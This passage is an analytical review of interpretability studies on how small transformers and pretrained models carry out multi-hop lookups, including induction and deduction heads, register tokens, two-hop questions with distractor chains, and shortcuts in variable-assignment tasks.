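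The first useful heads were an exception, because removing them raised the error only to between 0.05 and 0.1. Muşat attributes this to their indirect role, which is to enable later heads to work rather than to contribute directly to the output. The test's design also matters, because the first head attaches the labels that later heads use to find their targets. He had already set those later heads' attention by hand, so they no longer needed the labels. The ablations are good evidence for the route that the symbols take through the model, but much weaker evidence for how the heads find the right positions. Testing that would require changing the labels and letting the later heads' attention change in response.

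### Heads that appear one after another

A fourth model, with 24 layers of one head each and no MLPs, learned four-step chains. Muşat saved it at regular intervals during training and measured when the average attention along each connection in the final circuit passed 50%.

The model improved slowly for the first 450 of 800 epochs (rounds of training). Then heads in layers 14 and 21 abruptly formed an induction circuit that retrieved the first symbol. Soon after, a head in layer 22 began using that circuit to retrieve the second. Heads in layers 23 and 24 later retrieved the third and, after a long delay, the fourth. The complete circuit was less tidy than those of the three smaller models because it had several connections between the same positions. Replacing the attention maps with idealised ones raised the error from 0.031 to 0.045.

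Muşat concludes that the intermediate targets let a model build the mechanism one head at a time. This conclusion fits the order in which all his models learned the symbols, although he traced the heads in only one of them. It also helps explain why the circuit isn't the shortest possible. Adding a head that retrieves one more symbol lowers the loss immediately, whereas replacing several existing heads with a more compact arrangement could raise the loss before lowering it. Not every model learns hop by hop, though, as Urrutia and colleagues showed with their letter task.

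### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a task that looks more like search. The input lists the edges of a binary tree, each as a parent followed by its child, and then names a leaf as the goal and the tree's root. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal. A small example is

```
edges   9 4   3 9   7 3   7 5
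goal    4
root    7
```

and the correct output is 3, 9, 4. At the root, the model must choose between 3 and 5, and nothing in the root's own edges indicates which is right. But every node has only one parent, so the route is easy to find in the other direction. The parent of 4 is 9, the parent of 9 is 3, and the parent of 3 is 7. Finding the path is therefore a pointer-chasing problem that starts at the goal, and the model has to solve it before it can output the first step.

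The model had six layers with one head each, 128 dimensions in the residual stream and 1.2 million parameters. It trained on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes with their edges in random order. It output the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. There are more than $10^{19}$ such trees, which rules out memorisation. Training on whole paths may have helped in the same way as Muşat's intermediate targets, because the steps near the goal need only a few lookups.

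In layer 1, the head copies each parent to its child's position. A linear probe could decode the complete edge from the child's position almost perfectly after this layer but hardly at all before it. The head also copies the goal to the last position.

From layer 2 onwards, the heads climb the tree. Each one takes the latest node stored at the last position, finds the place where that node appears as a child, and copies the parent from there. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. In the example, the last position receives the following nodes:

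| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node copied to the last position | 4 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

Node 7 is where the path currently stands, so the next step is 3.

A deduction head is an induction head in reverse, because it returns what came before the matching token instead of what came after. Brinkmann and colleagues describe it as key composition, but their account seems to fit query and value composition better, because the query comes from the goal that the first head delivered, the key is the child's own token, and the copied content is the parent that the first head put at the child's position.

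They tested the climb with causal scrubbing. This method replaces a component's output with its output on another input, chosen so that the model's behaviour should not change if the proposed explanation is correct. If the head in layer 4 encodes only the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node there, even if the trees differ elsewhere. For paths of up to five edges, such replacements preserved nearly all of the model's performance. This is stronger evidence than Muşat's ablations because it tests what each head's output represents and does not constrain the other heads' attention.

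### Longer paths than the model has layers for

The first layer does the setup and each later layer climbs one edge, so six layers can climb only five edges. Many paths in a 16-node tree are longer. On these paths, the first four heads still behaved as described, but the last two behaved differently, and the same replacements now made the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It does this at positions whose tokens carry no information it still needs, such as separators or parents it has already copied elsewhere. The model uses these positions, which they call register tokens, as working memory. Each one tends to start from a particular node. The goal comes later in the input and can't affect what these positions compute, so the model prepares partial paths that may not be needed. In the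 last layers, the final position copies a partial path that overlaps its own. If it has climbed from `g` to `b`, and a register token holds the path from `b` up to `a`, the final position can jump straight to `a`.

A probe recovered the partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4, with a score of about 93 out of 100. The researchers took the probe's target paths from the attention maps, so this evidence is not independent of the maps. Patching gave more convincing evidence. When they replaced the register tokens' vectors with those from another tree, the output didn't change on paths of up to four edges and barely changed at five, but it changed significantly on longer ones.

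The model also has a fallback that requires no climbing. Its last two heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges makes its child less likely as the next step and its parent more likely. For most nodes inside the tree the two effects roughly cancel, while leaves become less likely. The heads skip the edges to the current node's children, so those that have children of their own become more likely. Choosing one of them is often a good guess on a long path, because a path that uses most of the 16 nodes has few side branches. The high accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the model always finds the goal by following edges.

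The analysis is also limited to one trained model, which had separate tokens for a node as parent and as child. The model was trained on shuffled edges, but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. They report preliminary signs that the model handles other orders with similar mechanisms but different register tokens.

Much of this complexity arises because the model must find the route without writing out intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one-layer transformers on the same kind of tree. Such a model can learn the task if it is allowed to write out the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it, because each written step needs only one lookup.

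### From trees to graphs

In a general directed graph, a node can have several parents, so even a search that starts at the goal has to consider alternatives. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained models on graphs without loops and reconstructed their computations from interventions on individual attention weights. In these models, every node stores the set of nodes it can reach, and each layer merges overlapping sets. This is the same operation as joining partial paths at the register tokens, but it happens at every node. It was probably easier because the models had no causal mask, so a node listed early could also use edges that came later.

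The sets can double in size with every layer, but the models often merged sets smaller than the largest available. The paper attributes this to the models having more layers than they needed. For example, one model had six layers for searches of up to 20 steps, which is too few layers to advance one step per layer but more than enough for doubling.

Whether training succeeded also depended on the random seed. With 14 seeds for each graph size, fewer runs learned the task as the graphs grew, and larger models didn't solve the problem. Models that did learn the task could look further ahead than those theorists have built by hand. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* constructs models with $k\ge3$ layers that look $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is nine steps with six layers, while the trained six-layer model handled 20. The construction shows that this much lookahead is possible but doesn't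 set an upper limit.

### What differing circuits mean for interpretability

Most of these models didn't use a shorter solution that was available to them. They seem to work in parallel only as much as their depth requires. Muşat's 12-layer models had enough layers to solve three hops even with an unnecessary head. Brinkmann's model joined partial paths only when the goal was too far away to reach by climbing. *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) describes a four-layer model that completed four hops in a similar chain task. One layer paired up symbols, which left three layers for four hops, so some hops had to happen at the same time. This pattern is tentative because the models and tasks differ in many ways. But if it holds, lower bounds on depth are a poor guide to what a model with dozens of layers does on a short chain.

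The variation among Muşat's three models is a more serious problem for interpretability, because they shared the same task and training recipe. An accurate analysis of any one of them would still have been misleading about the other two. They share only the first step, so they don't meet even the standard of weak universality. *Position* (2026) observes that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single point in training. It cites work in which the general mechanism was consistent across model sizes and training checkpoints while the particular neurons varied, but also cases in which the mechanism itself varied.

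In a follow-up, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) investigated where such differences come from. They describe the weights of attention-only models with a small number of coordinates, each standing for an elementary action, such as matching a token with itself or looking one position back. They prove that if a model starts with weights of this form, training keeps them in this form, but they rely on experiments to argue that ordinary training ends up near such weights. In a simplified setting, the starting values determined which of several circuits a model learned, and the boundaries between outcomes were sharp, so two models with nearly identical initial weights can end up with different circuits.

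Reported circuits can differ for reasons other than differences between models. In very small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced the same network's behaviour perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that an automatic search, given different inputs, returned circuits that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. In pretrained language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from other inputs. It also found that alternative circuits were more common when a model's predictions were uncertain.

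Muşat reduced this risk by using the same procedure on all three models and checking that every part of each circuit was necessary. But he checked this with the other heads disabled, so the intact models could have had backup routes. Replacing the symbol at an intermediate position halfway through the layers of the intact models could separate the two explanations. If `d` has already reached position 4 in one model but not in another, only the first should change its answer when position 4 receives a different symbol. Repeating this test with many random seeds, and with three layers as well as 12, would show whether models converge on the same circuit when they have no extra layers.

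## Two-hop questions with distractors, from a three-layer model to pretrained models

Muşat's 12-layer models had far more layers than they needed, which may be why they learned different circuits. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, studied two-hop questions in a model with only the three layers it needed, each with one head. They also tested pretrained language models on similar questions and argued that both kinds of model guess in the same way before they learn to follow the chain.

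### The question in English

One of their templates produces prompts like this:

```
Alice is the mother of Kate. Lucy is the mother of Emma.
Kate is the mother of Ruby. Emma is the mother of Anna.
Therefore, Alice is the grandmother of
```

The target chain goes from Alice through Kate, the bridge, to Ruby, the endpoint and correct answer. Lucy, Emma and Anna form a distractor chain. The six templates covered family relations, geography, biology and time zones. Many used invented place and species names so that the model couldn't rely on outside knowledge. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out the bridge, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the first token of the correct endpoint.

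The main test model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. It answered correctly when the prompt contained only the target chain. Adding one distractor chain roughly halved the probability of the correct endpoint in all four subject areas. With up to five chains in the prompt, the correct endpoint was about as likely as any particular wrong one.

We would expect this from a model that guesses among the endpoints. Llama 2's success without distractors is not evidence that it can follow two hops, because a single chain has only one endpoint to guess.

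Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts, each with one distractor chain. After 1,000 training steps with a batch size of four, the model gave the correct endpoint a high probability, even in prompts with four distractor chains.

### Guessing by cancellation

The small model saw the same kind of problem as a row of symbols. With two chains, an input could be

```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
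symbol     a  b  d  e  b  c  e  f  a
```

The pairs are `a b`, `d e`, `b c` and `e f`, and the correct output after the final `a` is `c`. The real inputs had five chains, in random order and often interleaved, with symbols redrawn each time from a vocabulary of 30. Each chain's first pair always came before its second. The model contained MLPs, but skipping them barely changed its accuracy, so attention did nearly all the computation needed for the task.

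Over the first 400 or so training steps, the model learned to divide its probability about equally among the five endpoints, which made it right about a fifth of the time. Guessing among five endpoints instead of all 30 symbols lowers the loss from $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$ to $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$, so training strongly favors it. Around step 800, the accuracy rose abruptly towards 100%.

Even guessing requires some work, because the model has to rule out the bridges. Position 2 can't know that its `b` will begin another pair at position 5, since the causal mask hides everything to its right. According to Guo and colleagues, the model solves this by subtraction. In layer 2, the second symbol of every pair attends equally to all earlier first symbols and collects them. In layer 3, the last position attends equally to all the second symbols. Each of these adds to the score of its own symbol and lowers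 the scores of the first symbols it has collected. If every contribution had size 1, the example would work out as follows:

| Symbol | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtracted | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | −4 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

The endpoints `c` and `f` tie for first place. The tree-searching model of Brinkmann and colleagues used similar arithmetic, with the signs reversed, to avoid leaves.

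The researchers checked this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate vector to see which symbols it makes more likely. At step 400, an endpoint's value vector in layer 3 raised the endpoint's own score by 7.14, lowered the scores of earlier bridges by 1.55, and had almost no effect on later bridges. One subtraction of that size wouldn't cancel a bridge's own contribution, so the model probably needs several. If so, it should most often err by picking a bridge whose second pair comes near the end, because few positions are left to subtract it. Guo and colleagues don't report which bridges the model picked.

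The paper's account of layer 1 at this stage is inconsistent. In the main text, each second symbol copies its partner, while in the appendix, attention at step 400 is spread evenly over all earlier tokens. The model could guess under either account, because first and second symbols alternate and it can tell them apart by position. But if the appendix is right, the model had not yet learned to link the two symbols of a pair at this stage.

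A similar plateau occurs with a single hop. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a model that had to retrieve one of two labels in its input. The model first learned to choose between the two at random, with about 50% accuracy, then suddenly reached 99.99% as induction heads formed. Guessing among plausible answers therefore seems to be a common first stage in learning to retrieve.

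### Querying one link after another

After the jump in accuracy, the attention maps show a different method, which Guo and colleagues call the sequential query mechanism:

1. In layer 1, the second symbol of each pair copies the first. Position 2 now also holds `a`, and position 6 also holds `b`.
2. In layer 2, the last position searches for a copied `a`. It finds one at position 2 and takes the `b` there.
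3. In layer 3, the last position searches for a copied `b`. It finds one at position 6 and takes the `c`.

Layer 3 uses the symbol that layer 2 retrieves as its query, so this is query composition. Layer 1 prepares the keys for both searches. Following $k$ hops this way takes $k+1$ layers.

The attention maps support this account, as does the fact that the relevant attention weights rise together at the jump. Value vectors also overlapped with the symbols' starting vectors even less than random vectors would, which suggests that a position can store copied symbols separately from its own. The researchers did not test the mechanism by patching or by ablating heads.

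### Joining the chain before reading the question

Guo and colleagues adapted another method, which they call the double induction head, from the theoretical doubling construction of Sanford and colleagues. Layer 1 is the same. In layer 2, position 6, which holds `c` and a copied `b`, attends to the earlier `b` at position 2 and copies the `a` stored there. The endpoint `c` now carries the label `a`, and `f` gets the label `d` in the same way. The two links are therefore joined before the model uses the question, and in layer 3 the last position attends directly to `c` by matching the label `a`.

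They report that their trained model did not do this, even though the method is theoretically optimal in the number of layers. With two hops, however, joining links in advance saves no layers, since following one link per layer also takes three. It can first save a layer at three hops, where following one link per layer takes four. Three are enough if, in layer 2, the last position copies the chain's second symbol while the endpoint copies the same symbol as its label, so that layer 3 can match the two. The result therefore doesn't show that training tends to produce a deeper circuit when a shallower one would work. It also doesn't conflict with the signs of doubling in Sanford and colleagues' models, which had to follow longer chains with few layers.

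The tasks also differ in the order of the links. In the k-hop task, every hop leads to the left. Here the second hop leads from position 2 to position 6, and the k-hop rule would return a blank because no `b` comes before position 2. In the double induction head, the endpoint has to collect the source because position 2 can't collect the endpoint, which lies to its right.

In layer 3, the last position attends to the correct endpoint in both methods, so attention there can't distinguish them. They differ in layer 2, where the last position attends to the bridge in one method and the endpoint attends to the bridge in the other. The trained model's layer-2 attention map shows the last position attending only to the bridge of the target chain.

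Patching would be a stronger test. We can run a second input, `a e d b b c e g a`, in which the bridges in the first two pairs have swapped places and `g` has replaced `f`. Its correct answer is `g`. We then copy the vector at one position after layer 2 into the original run. The two methods predict different results:

| | Sequential query | Double induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 that the answer depends on | 9 to 2 | 6 to 2 |
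| Attention in layer 3 that the answer depends on | 9 to 6 | 9 to 6 |
| Answer after patching position 9 | f | c |
| Answer after patching position 6 | c | c loses its label `a`, so the lookup fails |

The `f` in the table would be especially informative because it is not the correct answer to either input. The model could only produce it if the last position carried `e` as a pointer and looked it up among the original pairs.

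A purely behavioural test could also help distinguish the two methods by putting the second pair of a chain before the first, as in `b c a b a`. The sequential method would still work, because the last position can attend to both pairs. The double induction head would fail, because the source would come after `c`, and `c` can't attend to later tokens. Success would therefore be good evidence against the double induction head, but a failure could have other causes, because the training data never contained this order.

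### A model with three parameters

To explain the sudden jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the sequential mechanism to three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which measure how strongly the heads in layers 1, 2 and 3 favour the right position. They write the share of attention that a score $u$ wins against $M$ competitors with a score of zero as

$$S(u,M)=\frac{e^u}{e^u+M}.$$

With $N$ standing for the length of the input, the shares of attention in the three layers are then

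$$w_1=S(\alpha,N),\qquad w_2=S(\beta w_1,2N),\qquad w_3=S(\gamma w_1w_2,2N),$$

and the loss falls as $w_3$ grows. The formulas show why progress is slow at first. Strengthening the head in layer 3 achieves little while $w_1$ and $w_2$ are tiny, because it has almost nothing to match. Strengthening the first two heads achieves little while $\gamma$ is near zero, because layer 3 ignores what they deliver. Once all three have grown somewhat, each makes the others more useful and they increase together.

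In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped sharply. As the researchers had predicted, it didn't show the transformer's gradual early improvement, because the simulation had no way to guess. They take this to confirm that learning to guess caused the transformer's slow phase and that the sequential mechanism caused the sharp drop.

The simulation shows that the sequential mechanism is enough to produce a sudden drop. It is weaker evidence that this mechanism caused the drop in the transformer, because the simulation had no other way to improve. A direct test would be to train the transformer with attention from the last position to the bridges blocked in layer 2, and check whether the drop still happens. The paper also gives explaining why training favours the sequential mechanism over the double induction head as one reason for building the simulation,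 but the simulation can't explain this because it doesn't include both mechanisms.

### What carries over to pretrained models

Guo and colleagues infer that Llama 2 is at the stage just before the small model's jump. They predicted that fine-tuning would move it to the sequential mechanism, so training with one distractor chain would be enough for it to handle several. The prediction about several chains was correct, and because they made it in advance from the small model's behavior, it is more persuasive than an explanation fitted afterwards.

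But the prediction is about behaviour, and models with other mechanisms would pass the same test. A model with a double induction head, for example, also finds the right endpoint among any number of chains, because each endpoint carries the name of its source. The success is mainly evidence against shortcuts that work only with two chains.

Llama 2's guessing before fine-tuning doesn't show what mechanism it uses either. In the biology template, for example, the prompt calls one name a genus and another a family, then asks for the family. A model can pick out the endpoints from this wording without subtracting the bridges. The family-relations template is closer to the symbolic task because both links use the same words.

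There is even less evidence about the course of learning. Guo and colleagues compared Llama 2 only before and after fine-tuning, so we don't know whether it improved abruptly. They also tested Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B without fine-tuning. With one distractor chain, all three behaved much like Llama 2. With more distractors, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave the correct endpoint a higher probability, while OLMo gave it a lower one. The researchers suggest that the two stronger models are close to the jump. The models may instead have a partly reliable way of following links, which could have developed gradually.

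Questions about facts stored in the weights provide some evidence that pretrained models perform lookups sequentially. For "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", *Hopping Too Late* reports that models identify John Lennon in early layers and his spouse only in later ones. The small model follows the same order, but it gets its facts from the prompt, so the heads involved may be quite different.

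The patching test for the small model would also work on the fine-tuned Llama 2, with names in place of symbols. If the model first fetches the bridge and then looks it up, patching the last position at increasing depths should change the answer from `c` to `f` and then to `g`. If it has joined the links in advance, the answer should change directly from `c` to `g`.

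## Variable assignment programs and how the lookup is learned

Guo and colleagues' three-layer model followed only two links, through bare pairs of symbols. Two other studies trained 12-layer transformers on lists of variable assignments with longer chains. In both, the models learned shortcuts before they learned to follow chains, and the later study traced what happened to the shortcuts afterwards.

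### Chains of plus and minus signs

In LEGO, short for Learning Equality and Group Operations, each line of a program copies a variable or flips its sign. The lines come in random order:

```
q = -p;   s = -r;   r = +q;   p = +1
```

The model has to output the value of every variable, which here is 1 for `p` and `s` and −1 for `q` and `r`. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* and trained BERT and ALBERT on chains of 12 lines. BERT is a transformer without a causal mask, so its tokens can attend in both directions. ALBERT is a version of BERT that applies one layer's weights 12 times.

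Following such a chain takes two kinds of attention, which Zhang and colleagues call association and manipulation. An association head connects the `q` in `r = +q` with the `q` in `q = -p`. A manipulation head carries the value across the equals sign within a line. The researchers found heads with both patterns in BERT after its ordinary pretraining on text, before any training on LEGO programs.

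To test whether these patterns help, the researchers trained a randomly initialized BERT model on random data until its heads reproduced them. They then trained this model on LEGO. On chains longer than those in training, it did much better than a model trained on LEGO from scratch. Much of the benefit of pretraining therefore seems to come from the attention patterns rather than from knowledge of language. But they did not ablate these heads in the pretrained model, so we don't know how much it relied on them.

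Models that started from random weights also found a shortcut. They learned the value of the last variable in the chain before almost all the others. Its name occurs only once, so it is easy to spot, and its value depends only on whether the program has an odd or even number of minus signs, so a model can get it right by counting them instead of following links. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation based on the order of learning, but did not trace the computation. When they trained models on the first five variables and the last one, accuracy on the six in between fell sharply.

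### Sixteen assignments and a question

A LEGO program contains a single chain, whereas the programs of Wu and colleagues contain several, so the model must choose between them. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line such as `#w:`, after which the model must output the root value of `w`. Variables are single letters, values are single digits, and the queried variable is one to four hops from its root value. Some distractor chains are separate from the queried chain, while others branch off it.

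The researchers generated 500,000 programs and used 450,000 of them for training and 49,000 for testing. Their model resembles GPT-2, with 12 layers, eight heads per layer, 512 dimensions in the residual stream and 37.8 million parameters. It started from random weights and learned to predict every next token of the program, not just the answer. Its test accuracy rose in two sharp jumps, which separate three phases:

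| Phase | Training steps | Test accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 800 | about 12% | Outputs a digit, but has no way to tell which |
| 2 | 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly copies the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 3 | 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | Finds the root value on any line |

In phase 2, the model was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases at similar points in training. In another run, the researchers withheld a tenth of the variable-number pairs from training, and the model learned just as well, so it had not memorised the pairs.

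### Why the number on line 1 is a good guess

The line-1 rule scores well because of how the researchers generated the programs. The first line always assigns a number, since there is no earlier variable to refer to. Each later line has a 30% chance of assigning a number and otherwise refers to an earlier variable, which the generator chooses with probability proportional to the cube of that variable's chain length.

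Suppose a program starts like this:

```
a = 5
b = a
c = 7
```

The chains ending at `a` and `c` have length 1 and the chain ending at `b` has length 2, so `a` and `c` each have weight 1 and `b` has weight 8. If the fourth line refers to an earlier variable, it picks `b` with probability 8/10, and the new variable inherits the 5 from line 1 with probability 9/10. If it picks `b`, the new variable has length 3 and weight 27, and the next reference leads back to line 1 with probability 36/37, or about 97%. Long chains therefore keep growing, and chains that start late rarely catch up.

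The generator chooses the queried variable with the same weights, then discards programs until one-, two-, three- and four-hop programs are equally common. This balancing doesn't remove the link between long chains and early lines, so the root value in a four-hop program is still usually near the top. But in a one-hop program, the answer can be on any line with a number. There are 5.5 such lines on average before the balancing, and all have the same weight. The model accordingly did worse on one-hop programs than on longer chains during phase 2.

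The researchers introduced the cubic weights because, in early experiments with simpler sampling, models could use a different shortcut: picking the value at the end of the longest chain. The weights produced long distractor chains, which made that shortcut unreliable, but they also made line 1 a much better guess.

### How the root value reaches the question

To trace the mechanism in the trained model, Wu and colleagues changed the root value of each program and patched the resulting activations into the original run. When the chain `k = 2`, `j = k`, `w = j` from the start of this report appears further down in a 16-line program with the question `#w:`, the 2 moves along the right-hand sides of the assignments, from its own position to the `k` in `j = k` and then to the `j` in `w = j`. It then moves to the `w` in the question and finally to the colon, where the model outputs the answer.

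The transfers between assignments happen in layers 6 to 9, and the value reaches the queried variable by layer 10. The researchers also patched individual heads, using only programs whose answer was below line 2. In their notation, 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6.

| Transfer | Heads |
|---|---|
| First hop, to the second assignment | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| Second and third hops | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
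| To the output position | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops. This suggests that the intermediate results have a similar format at each link, so the same head can read them.

This is the line-by-line method. Guo and colleagues' model instead did all its lookups at the last position, and the order of the data is enough to explain the difference. In their inputs, the answer came after the link that depended on it, so the causal mask prevented the model from passing the answer from link to link. In the programs of Wu and colleagues, every reference points to an earlier line, which the mask allows the model to read.

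Because the question comes last, the model passes values along before the input shows which chains are distractors, so it probably resolves many of the distractor lines too.

Wu and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a probing experiment. They trained linear probes on the newline token after each assignment to recover the values of all the variables defined so far. At the best layer, the probes recovered 30.9% of the values, and the complete list in only 8.9% of cases. They infer that the model tracks only the bindings it needs rather than the whole program state. But a relay along the right-hand sides would leave each variable's value on its own line, where a probe on a single newline vector would miss it. A better test would probe each line's right-hand side for that line's value, including distractor lines.

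### Separate subspaces for names and numbers

For the relay to work, the right-hand position of each line must hold the name of the variable being defined as well as its value. When the model reaches the `j` in `w = j`, it has to find the line that defines `j`. In `j = k`, the value is at the `k` position, so that position must also carry the name `j`. An induction head similarly requires each position to carry information about the token before it.

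Wu and colleagues found evidence of this arrangement in the residual stream just before layer 6. They reduced the 512-dimensional vectors at the right-hand positions to 256 principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. They then trained two linear classifiers on these components, with a penalty that forced each to rely on only a few. The classifier for the number on the line kept 10 components, and the classifier for the name on its left kept 26.

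The counts match the number of digits and letters, but they depend partly on the strength of the penalty, so the match alone is not a discovery. The interventions are more informative. Swapping only the 10 number components between an original and a counterfactual program changed the model's behaviour as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the 26 name components did so in 87.08%. The name swaps also test how the model handles labels, which root-value patching does not test.

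Such swaps can still work through a path that the model doesn't normally use. The components were selected with classifiers because they predict names and numbers, but the model may not use every one. The results show that the two kinds of information are largely separable at this depth, but not which heads attach the labels or how the later heads match them.

### Where the traced route breaks off

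In four-hop programs, the patching signal disappears after the right-hand side of the second assignment. If the model passed the value along one assignment at a time, the value would go through the third and fourth assignments before reaching the question. Wu and colleagues also report weaker signals at those positions in three-hop programs, and attribute this to the difficulty of tracking longer chains. Difficulty alone is not a convincing explanation, because the model answers nearly all these programs correctly, which means the value must still reach the output.

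Several positions may carry the value at once, so that replacing one is not enough to change the answer. Alternatively, the model may join some of the links before it moves the value. It could first record at the fourth assignment that its chain leads to the second, then copy the value directly from the second assignment to the question. Patching root values would miss this step too. Patching several positions together, or redirecting a link such as `j = k` without changing the root values, could help distinguish these possibilities.

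A test on longer chains also suggests that the model doesn't rely on the relay alone. It had trained on at most four hops, but it remained highly accurate on up to 13 when the answer was not on line 1 or 2. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic mechanism. But a relay that moves one link per layer can't be that mechanism, because a chain of 13 assignments needs 12 transfers between lines and at least one more to the question, and the model has only 12 layers.

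The model might join links in parallel, as in pointer doubling, but long chains may also have been easier because they left fewer wrong answers to choose from. If the test programs had 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain left only three lines for distractors, so the program contained at most four numbers. The number on line 1 was never the answer in this part of the test, which left at most three possible answers. A model that had lost track of the chain could still make a good guess. Longer programs with more distractors would test the same number of hops more fairly.

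### The line-1 rule in the final model

The model kept the line-1 rule after it had learned to follow chains. In layer 1, it copies the number on line 1 to the colon. In programs whose answer was on line 1, patching the colon's vector just after this step changed the fully trained model's answer in more than 80% of cases. The line-2 rule had a similar effect early in training but later disappeared. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism builds on the line-1 rule and overrides it only when necessary. They contrast this with the usual account of grokking (a sudden improvement on new data late in training), in which the model discards its early shortcuts.

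It is less clear how the model decides when to override the rule. After the patch, the colon holds a new digit while line 1 still contains the original. If the relay carried the original along the chain, the later layers should restore it, just as they replace the line-1 number when the answer is elsewhere, but they usually don't. The simplest explanation is that the relay mostly omits the number on line 1. The colon would then hold that number by default, unless a number arriving through the relay replaced it.

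On programs like those in training, this combination always gives the right answer, because a chain that doesn't end on any other line must end on line 1. The rule would then cause no errors for training to correct. A default can cover only one line, which might also be why the line-2 rule disappeared. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that in programs of two or more hops with the answer on line 1, the number moves directly to the colon.

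The rule causes errors when programs differ from those in training. In tests on programs of 2 to 25 lines, accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but for answers on line 1 it dropped sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. In the training programs, the number on line 1 is always 64 tokens before the colon. A head that had learned to look back about that far would miss the number in a much shorter or longer program, and the relay apparently does not compensate. Accuracy on line-1 answers also fell as chains grew longer. The model therefore fails on some of the programs that look easiest, and a test set that resembles the training data doesn't reveal this.

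Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) give another example of a shortcut that limits a model in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*. They trained BERT and ALBERT on three small LEGO tasks in succession. Each task used one reflection of a triangle, which works like a minus sign because reflecting twice restores the original. On the first task, both models perfectly learned the four variables they had trained on, but only ALBERT could also resolve the fifth and sixth, where BERT was at chance. ALBERT also learned the later tasks faster than the first, while BERT gained less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs failed on the later tasks. Both models forgot each task almost completely once they moved on to the next.

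Redman and colleagues then tested problems that combined operations from different tasks, and both models failed. Training on data that gradually mixed the tasks enabled ALBERT, but not BERT, to solve them. They attribute BERT's continued failure to an entrenched shortcut. This suggests that whether a shortcut persists depends on the architecture as well as the data. Reusing one layer, as ALBERT does, favours a procedure that repeats the same step, and such a procedure also works on longer chains.

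### Why following the chain comes late

Wu and colleagues describe when the mechanism appeared but do not explain why it took thousands of steps longer than the shortcuts. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Jiangrui Zhao and Xiaoting Du attribute the delay to competition during training. Tokens such as `=` and `;` are frequent and easy to predict from their neighbours. The link between a variable and its definition is rarer and spans a longer distance, and its learning signal is weak at first.

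Their argument has two main parts. The first concerns the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss changes fastest. Let $e$ be the difference between the current weights and their best values. Near the best values, the loss is roughly quadratic, and the gradient is

$$g=\sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k\cdot e)\,v_k ,$$

where the $v_k$ are perpendicular directions in weight space and $\lambda_k$ is the curvature of the loss along each of them. Zhao and Du assume that the curvature is much greater along the directions that matter for syntax, and that the remaining error is of similar size in all directions. If both kinds of pattern involve equally many directions and the curvature for syntax is ten times as great, then the syntactic part of the gradient is ten times as large. They call the result gradient starvation.

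This formula explains slow learning but not competition. If gradient descent takes steps of size $\eta$, each step multiplies the error along direction $k$ by $1-\eta\lambda_k$, regardless of the errors in other directions. In this model, variable lookup would be slow because its curvature is low. Syntax would delay it only indirectly, since steep directions limit how large $\eta$ can be without making training unstable. Zhao and Du trained with AdamW, which weakens this limit by rescaling each weight's step according to its recent gradients. The model also predicts gradual improvement, so something else must cause the sudden jump.

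Attention provides a better candidate. Let $s$ be a head's score for the token it should attend to and $A$ the share of attention that this token receives. The effect of the score on the loss $\mathcal L$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial s}=A\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial A}-\sum_k A_k\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial A_k}\right),$$

where the sum runs over all the tokens that the head can attend to. The whole expression is proportional to $A$. If a punctuation mark outscores the right token by 5 and the other tokens hardly matter, then $A$ is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. The head receives almost no signal to raise the score, even if the right token would be very useful. Once $A$ begins to grow, the signal grows with it, which can produce a sudden change.

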